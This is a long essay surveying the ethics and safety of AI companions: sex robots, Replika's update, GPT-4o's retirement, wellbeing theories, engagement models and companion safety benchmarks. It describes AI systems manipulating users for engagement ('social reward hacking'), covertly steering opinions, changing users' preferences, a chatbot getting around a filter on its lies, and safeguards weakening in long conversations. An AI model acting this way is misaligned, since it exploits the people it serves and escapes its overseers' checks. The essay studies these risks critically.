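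Levy told Choi that it wouldn't matter if robots couldn't love. Customers know that a prostitute doesn't love them, he said, and they pay anyway. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson based her objection on this comparison. In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'* (2015), she argued that a man who buys sex attends only to his own wishes and treats the woman as a thing. She quoted one buyer who compared paying for sex to "renting a girlfriend or wife". Engineers who copy that relationship into a machine, she argued, reinforce a way of dealing with people in which only one side counts. She called for a campaign against sex robots.

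Danaher, Earp and Sandberg argue in *Should we campaign against sex robots?* that Richardson's account of sex work leaves out research that found mutual respect between many sex workers and their regular clients. They also find it unclear whether she wants a ban or only better designs. The robots' effect on how people treat each other is uncertain too, since a robot could encourage a violent user or satisfy him, and studies conflict on whether pornography increases sexual violence.

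Levy hoped that robots would reduce prostitution. Richardson reasonably replies that sex dolls and vibrators already exist, and she finds no sign that they have done so. She also notes that the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000, as the internet spread. But many other things changed in that decade, so these figures can't show that sexual technology increases demand.

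Part of her objection doesn't depend on such effects, because a product can express contempt for women even if nobody who buys it behaves any worse. Danaher and colleagues discuss Roxxxy, an early sex robot whose maker advertised a personality called "Frigid Farah" that shows reluctance when the user makes advances. They suggest that regulators could forbid such settings and require robots to signal consent clearly. In Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines*, the computer scientist Kate Devlin opposes a ban but partly shares Richardson's misgivings and wants more discussion of gender and sex in robotics. Leaked instructions for xAI's Ani discourage it from asking whether users are comfortable, which suggests that some developers haven't taken much notice of these concerns.

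The claim that companions train people to treat others badly may be easier to support for companions that aren't sexual. In the Stanford experiments on sycophancy, one conversation with a flattering chatbot left people less willing to apologise after a quarrel. Richardson is concerned about relationships in which only one party's needs count, and an AI friend or mentor with no needs of its own fits that description as well as a sex robot does.

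### What a maker owes people who are attached

In February 2023, days after Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app without warning. Companions that had previously taken part now changed the subject. Users wrote that their partners had turned cold or seemed to have had a lobotomy, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

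De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that the update had replaced their companion with someone else, and these users were more likely to mourn. People who post on a forum are probably more attached than most users, but the researchers found a similar pattern in experiments.

Sparrow would call much of this grief sentimental, because the companion hadn't loved anyone. But the users were still in pain, which the company had caused and could have foreseen. Years earlier, Turkle had given Furbies, small talking toys, to 30 schoolchildren. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Cynthia Breazeal, who led the design of a robot head called Kismet, felt a sharp sense of loss when she had to leave it behind at MIT, even though she understood exactly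 how it worked. Sony's robot dog AIBO was described as a "friend for life", but the company stopped making it in 2006.

A company that sells attachment takes on some responsibility for how that attachment ends. A therapist who closes her practice gives her patients notice and helps them find someone else. A companion company could similarly announce major changes in advance and let users keep their conversations. It could also let them move the persona to another company's service, since much of it is written instructions and stored memories. The copy might disappoint them, though, because the other company's language model would sound different.

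OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o was a harder case. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly restored it for paying users after many of them protested that they had lost a friend. Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In late January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be several hundred thousand people.

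OpenAI hadn't sold GPT-4o as a companion, so it had promised these users less than Luka had. GPT-4o was also the model behind the sycophantic update of April 2025, and it features in several of the lawsuits over deaths. A company shouldn't have to keep running a model that it has good reason to think is dangerous, however much some users love it. But two weeks is short notice for people who have talked to something every day for a year, and OpenAI had known since August how they would react. In the British trial, few of the people who took the chance to say goodbye felt worse for it.

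### If the companion had interests of its own

Everything so far assumes that companions feel nothing. Sparrow acknowledges that his argument would no longer apply if engineers gave a robot a real personality. But that would create a different problem, because the company would be selling someone it had made to want to please the customer.

The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that it can be acceptable to build robots that want to serve people. He imagines robots that matter morally as much as people do and whose strongest desire is to do laundry. Slavery is wrong partly because it forces people to act against their own desires, but these robots would be doing what they most want to do. Their makers would have chosen those desires, but humans don't choose their basic desires either, which come from genes and upbringing. On this view, a companion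 that longs to please its user, and succeeds, would have a good life.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They discuss a comic scene by the novelist Douglas Adams in which a talking cow, bred to want to be eaten, recommends cuts of itself to diners. They think something has gone wrong even though the cow is content, because it doesn't value its own life as it should. They argue that people who create an AI with a moral status like a human's should enable it to recognise its own worth and to explore values other than those its makers gave it.

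Their reply is more convincing for companions than for laundry robots, because someone who loves laundry can still think well of herself, while a companion whose every desire concerns one user has nothing else to fall back on if that user is cruel. Levy suggested to Choi that owners could program in the level of disagreement they want. That might make conversation livelier, but the partner still wouldn't be free to refuse, because its owner would decide how often it could.

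Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a current language model has interests. A persona's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, because its developer trained it to talk that way. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that AI systems should prompt emotional reactions that fit their actual moral status. If today's companions feel nothing, a character that begs its user not to leave breaks this rule by inviting pity for something that can't suffer. A system that did suffer but had learned to sound cheerful would also break it, and more dangerously, because users could overlook its suffering.

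Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every model it has released publicly, and that it would interview models before retiring them, partly in case their interests matter. A companion company could take the same precautions at little cost, and keeping the weights would also let it bring back a partner that users were grieving for.

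An advertisement that says an AI companion cares about its user misleads buyers if the companion doesn't care. If it does care, its maker is selling a being that can't leave.

### An honest companion

Suppose a company charged a flat fee for a companion that claimed feelings only within a story both sides knew to be fiction. The companion would never press anyone to stay, and the company would advertise it as software and give customers a year's notice before closing it. Sparrow would have few objections left where adults are concerned, since the product would be closer to his spinning top than to AIBO as Sony advertised it. The users' grievances over Replika and GPT-4o would mostly disappear too. These objections concern how companies sell companions, and a company could address most of them within months.

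Turkle's objection would be as strong as before, because the companion still wouldn't care about anyone. So would Richardson's, at least where the companion had no needs for the user to consider. The worry about servitude would grow if later models were more likely to have interests. All three objections apply to artificial companions as such, but they lead to different conclusions. Turkle gives people a reason to limit the place of companions in their lives. *Sex Robot Matters*, in which Richardson again describes relationships with sex robots as lacking reciprocity and empathy, gives designers a reason to change what they build. Only the worry about servitude, which depends on the possibility that the companion might be someone, would be a reason not to sell companions at all.

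It is unclear whether enough people would pay for the honest version. Some users of current companions already treat them as fiction and would lose little by switching to it. Others may be paying to feel that somebody is there, and they might soon lose interest in a product that kept reminding them otherwise. If most customers are in the second group, Sparrow's objection would apply to much more of the business than its advertising.

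## Is pleasing people the same as doing them good?

An honest companion could still be bad for someone who enjoys every minute with it. That depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing. The philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and each group implies a different answer about a companion that pleases its user perfectly.

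Imagine a retired teacher who spends every evening with such a companion and has stopped returning his sister's calls. The companion never bores or upsets him, and he is cheerful and wants nothing more.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, the teacher is doing well unless spending his evenings another way would give him more pleasure over his whole life. It makes no difference that his pleasure comes from software. A hedonist could still be unimpressed by current AI companions, since trials have found brief relief from loneliness but no lasting gain.

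Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. The theory requires the world to be as the person wants it, so feeling satisfied isn't enough. The companion gives the teacher what he wants if he wants a pleasant conversation, but not if he wants somebody to care about him, however sure he feels that somebody does.

Parfit raised a problem for desire theories that closely fits companion apps. Suppose someone gets you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. You wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy because you have a free supply for life. If wellbeing is just the sum of satisfied desires, every dose makes your life better and the person who addicted you did you a favour. Almost nobody believes that, so many desire theorists count only the desires people would have if they were calm and well informed, or only their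 desires about their lives as a whole.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A typical list includes friendship, knowledge, achievement and usually pleasure. The teacher has plenty of pleasure but is losing his relationship with his sister, and his companion can't replace it if nobody is there to care about him. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and something could count as good for a man even though he doesn't care about it at all.

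The three theories give the same answer in most actual cases. A companion that leaves someone miserable and alone is bad on all three, and an hour of harmless fun is fine. They differ on the user who is content but has little in his life besides the companion. A company that got very good at pleasing people would create more users like him.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you wouldn't know that you were in the machine. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. Philosophers usually set out the argument like this:

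1. If only pleasure matters to wellbeing, a life in the machine is better for you than any ordinary life with less pleasure in it.
2. A life in the machine isn't better for you than every such ordinary life.
3. So pleasure isn't the only thing that matters to wellbeing.

Nozick thought people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. He thought they also want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not, and to be in touch with a reality that people didn't make. An AI companion is much weaker than his experience machine, since its users know they are using it and can close the app, but "making a friend" was one of his examples of an experience the machine could simulate.

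The argument is valid, so critics attack the second premise, which rests largely on people's reluctance to plug in. Some of that reluctance may come from worries that Nozick asked his readers to set aside, such as the machine breaking down or their families having to cope alone.

Another possible cause is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine and could now stay or leave. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% did. When told they were really rich artists in Monaco, half still chose to stay.

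If people cared only about pleasure, the rich artists would have been keen to leave, and hardly anyone would have given up a tolerable life for an unknown one. If they cared about reality above all, nearly everyone would have left in every version. The groups were small, but the results suggest that much of the usual reluctance to plug in comes from attachment to a familiar life, and some from a preference for reality.

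Hedonists can reply that a preference for reality doesn't show that reality is good for anyone. People learn from childhood that false friends and false beliefs lead to pain, so they may still dislike them in an imaginary case where no pain follows. That could be right, but one could use the same kind of explanation to dismiss nearly any intuition about value, including those that make hedonism attractive.

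De Brigard's result also applies to AI companions. People who have used one for years will tend to want to keep it, and people who have never tried one will tend to find the idea repellent, so neither reaction is good evidence about whether life is better with one.

### Two selves sharing one user

A well-meaning company might let its users decide what is good for them and give them what they want. Most companies infer what users want from their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this inference can fail even when a company cares only about its users' welfare.

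In their example, a party guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right. The host can't tell from how fast the food disappears whether the guest wants more.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals, without thinking ahead. During a visit, the reflective self chooses only when the impulsive self isn't interested. It also decides whether to visit at all, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long. The model is about social media feeds, but it also applies to messages to an AI companion.

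Each visit has two phases. At first the reflective self is getting something out of the conversation. After each message there is a probability *q* that it still wants more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) messages on average. Each message is worth *v* to the reflective self and uses time that would have been worth *w* elsewhere. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user gains nothing more, but the impulsive self carries on after each message with probability *p*. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) messages on average, each costing *w*. The expected number of messages *T* and the user's considered benefit *B* are therefore:

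*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*B* = (*v* − *w*)/(1 − *q*) − *pw*/(1 − *p*)

The impulsive pull *p* raises the number of messages and lowers the benefit. In an illustration with invented numbers, *q* is 0.9, *v* is 2 and *w* is 1. The company makes its companion steadily harder to stop using and changes nothing else.

| Impulsive pull (*p*) | Messages per visit | User's considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
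| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (she stops visiting) |

A company that tracked only the middle column would see each change as an improvement until the last one, when its most active user deleted the app. In this version of the model, the setting that produces the most messages always leaves the user with no benefit, because the company can keep raising *p* until she is indifferent between visiting and staying away.

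Suppose another company makes its companion more interesting, so that the reflective self enjoys 19 messages instead of 10, with no impulsive pull. Its users also send 19 messages a visit, but their benefit is 19 rather than 1. The two companies' data on conversation length would look the same.

Some pull can also be worth having, because a funny companion is probably both better company and harder to leave. If *v* rose slightly with *p*, to 2 + 0.4*p*, the user's benefit would peak at 11 with *p* at 0.5, but messages would keep rising to about 24 a visit, where the benefit is again zero. A company that cared about its users would need to stop increasing *p* less than halfway to that point, and it couldn't tell when to stop from conversation lengths.

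One optimistic assumption in the model is that people correctly predict how a visit will affect them. Someone who underestimated the pull might keep visiting a companion with *p* at 0.95, send 29 messages each time and end up 9 worse off. People who keep wanting a chatbot as they come to like it less may be in a similar position.

Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's view as what the user really wants. That is reasonable for potato chips, but some people, on reflection, judge themselves harshly and regard any evening spent on fun as wasted. The model also keeps both selves' tastes fixed, however long the user keeps talking.

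### When the system changes what people want

People's tastes change, and a companion can help change them. Suppose a woman downloads one to practise for dating. Six months later, she has lost interest in dating and wants only to talk to the companion. It now gives her exactly what she wants, but that prospect would have dismayed her when she downloaded it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores the system's actions. In the paper's version, the score also depends on the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. The same person can therefore score the same action well in one state of mind and badly in another, and the designer has to decide which score counts.

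In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After three steps the total is:

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that maximises Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore always convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases with two possible states of mind and a permanent change. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing them.

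Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence work immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system uses it, while one that considers long-term effects might not. A companion that hints at a secret when its user says goodbye works similarly.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts and find a flaw in each. Six of them are:

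| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by changing people early so that they approve later |
| The user's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the user ends up approving |
| The user's at the start | The system holds people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help people to change for the better |
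| That of one version of the user, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every possible version's, compared with doing nothing | Often the only acceptable system is one that does nothing |

Deferring to the user's original wishes can go badly wrong, even though it sounds safest. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows this ambition pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted that.

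The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own suggestion. It accepts a system only if, for every state of mind θ the user could end up in,

expected score with the system, judged by θ ≥ expected score without it, judged by θ

This test is strict. The system fails it in the case of the woman who stopped dating because her earlier self would rate the outcome as worse than having no companion, even though she is now content. A companion that gave a shy man the confidence to make friends might also fail if some version of him would rather have been left alone.

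These two cases are mathematically the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if one keeps Bob's numbers but tells a different story about them. The scores can't show whether a change is corruption or growth, because they don't include what the person has come to want or how that happened.

This is awkward for a desire theorist, because "what the user wants" no longer gives the system a single aim. A hedonist still has a fixed aim, but has to accept the woman's new life if it is pleasant enough. An objective list theory gives a fixed aim and a reason to worry about her, if the list is right.

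### Socioaffective alignment

Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, and other researchers have proposed "socioaffective alignment", which starts from these changes. It means aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other. A reviewer would have to look at what happens to someone over months of use, as well as whether each reply was acceptable.

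They are most worried about a failure they call "social reward hacking". Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, a chatbot uses affection or other social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in a way that harms the user's long-term wellbeing. They quote a blogger who didn't want to fall in love with a chatbot, chatted for hours without a break, and ended up feeling "emotionally hijacked".

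The paper sets out three dilemmas, each of which it links to one of the needs in a well-established psychological theory.

The conflict between present and future selves concerns competence, the need to feel able to master things. A companion can give people what they want now or challenge them to develop. Replika's chief executive has asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises. A friend who never criticised you would be pleasant, but you might learn very little from him.

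The boundary between self and system concerns autonomy, the need to make choices that are one's own. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to. If an AI companion has spent a year shaping someone's tastes, it is hard to know how far that person's choices are still their own. Kirk and colleagues admit that nobody has a good practical way to tell legitimate changes of mind from undue influence.

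Relationships with AI may also compete with relationships between people, as Turkle fears, and so make it harder to meet the need for relatedness, or belonging. Lonely people tend to form stronger attachments to AI, which could in turn make them lonelier.

Appealing to needs is a sensible response to Carroll and colleagues' problem, because needs change less than preferences. The woman who no longer wants to date still needs to belong somewhere. The needs are in effect a short objective list, backed by decades of psychological research.

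Kirk and colleagues describe competence as the experience of mastering something and relatedness as the experience of belonging. If only the experience counts, a flattering companion could supply both, and so could Nozick's experience machine. A company that measured these needs with a questionnaire and trained its chatbot to improve the answers would have another proxy to exploit. To avoid this, someone would have to check whether people can actually do more than before, and whether anyone would notice if they were ill.

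The paper also doesn't explain how to weigh one need against another. It works best as a list of things to look for, and a company using it to write a training objective would have to supply most of the detail.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

A system designed to serve people's long-term good will sometimes refuse their requests. Critics can fairly call that paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own benefit. A chatbot company knows little about most of its users' lives. It also has money at stake, and could easily persuade itself that spending more time with its product is a form of personal growth.

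Carroll and colleagues illustrate the objection with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. The assistant must either overrule an adult about her own dinner or fail to give her the help she originally asked for.

One reply to the charge of paternalism is that no design is neutral. Training a companion to keep people talking already favors their impulses over their considered preferences, and training it on ratings favors whatever pleases them at the moment of rating. If interfering with people's choices is wrong, a company that exploits someone's impulses to keep her awake until three in the morning is doing it too, so it has little standing to object to paternalism.

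It also matters who sets the goal. An assistant that reminds Alice of her own rule is different from a company that decides she is overweight. Kirk and colleagues want systems to help people change only if the user has asked for that, and to do it through evidence and argument. A companion could ask a new user what he hopes to get from it and how much time he wants to spend, then ask again every few months. It would then hold him to a standard that he set and can revise. Paternalism also comes in degrees. A companion that mentions the time at midnight interferes much less than one that locks the user out.

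These replies answer most of the objection, but not the retired teacher's case. He has thought about it, is under no illusion, and wants his companion every evening. A company that restricted him for the sake of his relationship with his sister would be imposing its own list of goods on him. It should probably leave him alone, though it needn't encourage him, and it shouldn't have made his sister's calls easier to ignore. Children are different, because adults often overrule them for their own good.

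The reply also assumes that the system hasn't influenced what people say they want on reflection, but a year with a persuasive companion may have changed their answer.

### Two stories about a perfect pleaser

Two works of fiction imagine AI systems far more capable than any that exist trying to please people. Both are well known among people who worry about advanced AI, and they fit the theories of wellbeing well because one is about an AI that maximises happiness and the other is about an AI that satisfies values.

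In "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man called Stephen wakes up in a cell on Mars beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. An AI explains that its maker wished for people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including never to lie and never to tamper with anyone's mind. It concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners made for the purpose, so it moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else, and created ideal partners for both. Stephen loves his wife and is horrified. The AI knew he would be, and expects people to be considerably happier within about a week. One of the precautions shuts it down when 90% of humanity has asked for its death, but its changes remain in place.

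Yudkowsky assumes that the AI can do almost anything, that it understands what people would object to, and that understanding this doesn't make it care. He also assumes that its maker could write a long list of prohibitions and still leave out the one that mattered. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the AI lets people as they will be next week judge what it does to them today. Williams and Carroll's booking chatbot, which found a way around the filter on its lies, is a small real counterpart to the point about prohibitions.

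A consistent hedonist ought to approve of the AI's work if its forecast is right, and some of the story's first readers said the arrangement sounded rather good. Yudkowsky had argued against it the day before in *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), an essay about romantic partners that feel nothing. He thinks love is the most complicated pleasure people have because it involves another mind that wasn't designed to suit them, and that replacing that mind with something made to order would leave human life simpler and poorer. One reader replied that a well-designed partner needn't be easy, just as a chess program really tries to win. Another asked whether such a partner is worse than having nobody. Yudkowsky concedes that he can't show why his wish for humans to stay together should bind people who don't share it.

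"Friendship is Optimal" (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is a story about an AI that does not coerce people. As TV Tropes summarises it, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and the studio builds an AI to play its princess. The AI's only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It needs people's consent, and it offers to upload their minds into the game. TV Tropes says that by then the AI understands human psychology so well that it can arrange events until almost anyone agrees, and that some readers had to be told the story was meant as horror.

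In *Friendship is Optimal*, Iceman assumes that a company's product specification, including the part about ponies that mattered only to Hasbro, could become the permanent goal of an extremely powerful system. He also assumes that an AI could follow a rule about consent exactly while making refusal almost impossible. One reader on a science-fiction forum takes the cheerful view that most of humanity survives with its values satisfied, an absurdly lucky result for a species experimenting with such machines. But the same reader also wants much tighter rules on consent.

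Both stories remove the usual reasons for thinking a companion is bad for people, which makes them useful even though they aren't evidence about what real systems will do. Nobody in them is lonely or short of money, and hardly anyone wants to leave once they have settled in. Readers who still think something has gone wrong must value something besides pleasure or satisfied desires, or care a lot about how people came to have those desires.

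### How persuasive chatbots are now

Iceman's plot depends on an AI that can talk nearly anyone into nearly anything. Researchers have tested much more modest versions of this ability.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world-championship debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the humans had chosen their topics, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. The systems were also almost three times as good as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. The systems' advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

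These people had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to it. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

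| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change could easily be zero, since the plausible range is −1.6 to 3.7. The researchers measured the 21-point change straight after the conversation, so some of it may have faded later.

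The covert chatbot had few opportunities to make its argument about basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot's remarks were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that from one open conversation.

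People who used the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted to manipulate its users this way would have to do it more obviously, and would probably lose some of them.

This is consistent with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which finds no sign outside experiments of the influence that the experiments suggest. So there is good evidence that a chatbot can change people's minds about a policy when they sit down to discuss it, but little evidence that it can do so without their knowledge, and nothing here shows influence close to that of Iceman's princess.

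But a companion has opportunities that this chatbot lacked. It can try to influence how its user feels about the relationship every evening, because the relationship is what they talk about. An expression of affection also looks much less like bias than an argument about government payments. And the participants had talked to their chatbot for a month before it started arguing, while some people have talked to the same companion for years.

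Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. The AI systems in the experiments Simon discusses mostly offered arguments. A companion that says it would be lonely without its user also offers a reason, but that reason is false if the companion feels nothing, and the user has no way to check.

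Nobody has repeated the eight-week experiment with that kind of message. Researchers could randomly assign willing adults to a companion that either encouraged or gently questioned their reliance on it, then measure whether they saw their friends less and whether they still wanted to see them. Until someone runs that study, the small effect on political opinions is only weak evidence that a companion has little influence on whom people love and how they spend their evenings.

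## Can such a system be kept from harming its users?

A developer could give an AI companion a rule such as "do not harm the user", but the rule is hard to apply one reply at a time because harm can build up over replies that each seem harmless. Suppose a student complains about her friends, and her companion agrees that they sound thoughtless. A week later it tells her she can always talk to it instead, and when she skips a party, it says she deserved a quiet night. A kind friend might say any of these things, but after three months of such replies, the student may have stopped seeing anyone.

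The same replies could help somebody else, such as a man who is trying to leave an abusive partner and may need to hear that he deserves better. A chatbot that has only the user's side of the story can't easily tell the two cases apart. Developers can't easily learn from the results either, since they see the conversations but not what happens to the friendships.

Rare failures also add up for someone who talks to a companion every day. If each reply has the same independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* is:

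1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a user who gets 50 replies a day has a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful reply in a month. A developer who checked 100 replies before release would probably have seen no harmful ones.

### Instructions and safety training

The easiest guardrail to add is a line in the persona's instructions, such as one telling the character never to claim to be human. A developer can write it in minutes, and the model will usually follow it. But the model also responds to the rest of its instructions and to the user's requests, which may conflict with that line. In the British trial's tests, simulated users easily persuaded chatbots to drop the manner set by their written instructions.

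In safety training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies to dangerous messages, so that it responds well even when nobody has written a rule for the situation. This works best when a single message makes the danger clear, such as when a user asks for ways to hurt themselves.

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models behave as companions. They built 1,300 settings, each with an invented user, a companion to suit that user, and a situation likely to bring out one of 13 kinds of harm taken from Zhang and colleagues' study of Replika. One language model played the user and pressed for the harmful behaviour, while the model under test was given only its character and the conversation so far. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the companion had given in.

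GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 3.8% of these conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2%. This gap suggests that a companion company's choice of model may matter more than the instructions it gives the model. The simulated users were designed to provoke failures, so failure rates with ordinary users would presumably be much lower.

Even the safest models failed more often on tests of how a companion treats its partner. Across the five safest models, the failure rate was 9.5% for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, and 6.4% for everything else. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the tests for infidelity, in which a companion behaves like an unfaithful partner. Developers have probably trained these models mainly to avoid dangerous content, which does little to teach them to treat a partner well. Some users would also enjoy a plot with an unfaithful character.

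### Why role-play models did badly

Protecting users from harm can mean telling them something they would rather not hear. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) scored 28 models on this and nine other abilities, such as recognising emotions and staying with an uncertain feeling without rushing to fix it.

A model trained on real users' messages played 500 invented people. Each person had something to reveal at three depths, opened up only if the chatbot's replies earned it, and withdrew if the chatbot judged, lectured or hurried them. Every chatbot had a 20-exchange conversation with each person in English and another in Chinese, and models from three companies scored the results.

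In one example, a woman is afraid of getting married because she expects to lose control of her life. The warmest-sounding reply tells her the fear is normal and the couple will be very happy. She withdraws because the reply dismisses her fear. Liu and colleagues found that offering warmth in place of real help was the most common failure across the models.

The three models built for role-play came 24th, 26th and 28th in English. They were weakest at tolerating uncertainty, challenging the user gently and responding to the particular feeling the user described. Training a model to stay in character and keep a scene going doesn't teach it when to disagree. GPT-4o, which many users mourned when OpenAI retired it, came 27th.

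The low scores of three models from two companies don't establish that role-play training was the cause, since these models may also be older or smaller than the leaders. The two Doubao character models, whose names suggest versions from November 2025 and June 2026, scored 4.28 and 6.99 in English, so a role-play model can evidently improve substantially. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison and leaves out acute crises. Liu and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't certify a model as safe.

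They also found that models that were better at challenging people tended to get shallower disclosures from them, after allowing for the models' other abilities. A company that trained a companion to draw out deeper disclosures might therefore teach it to stop challenging users.

### What happens in longer conversations

Liao and colleagues ran their settings separately at four conversation lengths. On average, the ten models failed in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange, 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. A test of single replies would therefore miss most of the failures.

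A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail, so more failures in longer conversations don't by themselves show that safeguards wear down as people talk. The paper reports when failures began in the seven-exchange conversations, which makes it possible to roughly separate the two explanations.

| Exchange | Conversations that first failed here | Approximate risk per exchange, if none had failed yet |
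|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 11.3% | 6% |
| 4–5 | 7.8% | 5% |
| 6–7 | 4.5% | 3% |

The risk peaked early and then fell, so these data don't show safeguards weakening over seven exchanges. They don't rule it out either, because the weakest models and hardest settings had mostly failed before the risk fell, leaving the more robust ones. Seven exchanges is also very short compared with how long people use a companion. Better evidence of weakening comes from OpenAI, which has admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and from the toys and the red panda whose guardrails weakened when testers kept talking.

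Christina Lu and colleagues studied one possible cause in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They found a pattern in the internal activity of several open models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. The models stayed close to that character in conversations about coding but tended to drift from it in therapy-like conversations and when discussing their own nature. Models that had drifted further were more likely to reply harmfully. Limiting this drift reduced harmful replies without making the models much less capable.

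That remedy doesn't apply straightforwardly to companions, because a companion company wants its model to play characters other than the assistant. The company would have to work out which of the assistant's traits a character such as a jealous pirate should keep.

### Filters and monitors

A filter that checks one message at a time can catch an explicit threat or a request for drugs, but it would let through every reply the student received. A monitor also checks the conversation as a whole, so it might detect a companion slowly turning someone against her friends.

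Liao and colleagues trained a monitor called CompanionGuard on about 17,000 examples from their own tests. When a conversation turned harmful, they used the part just before the first harmful reply as a safe example and the same part with that reply as an unsafe one. This teaches the monitor to spot when a conversation becomes harmful. They then compared CompanionGuard with general-purpose models and existing guard models on 857 examples. The rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores.

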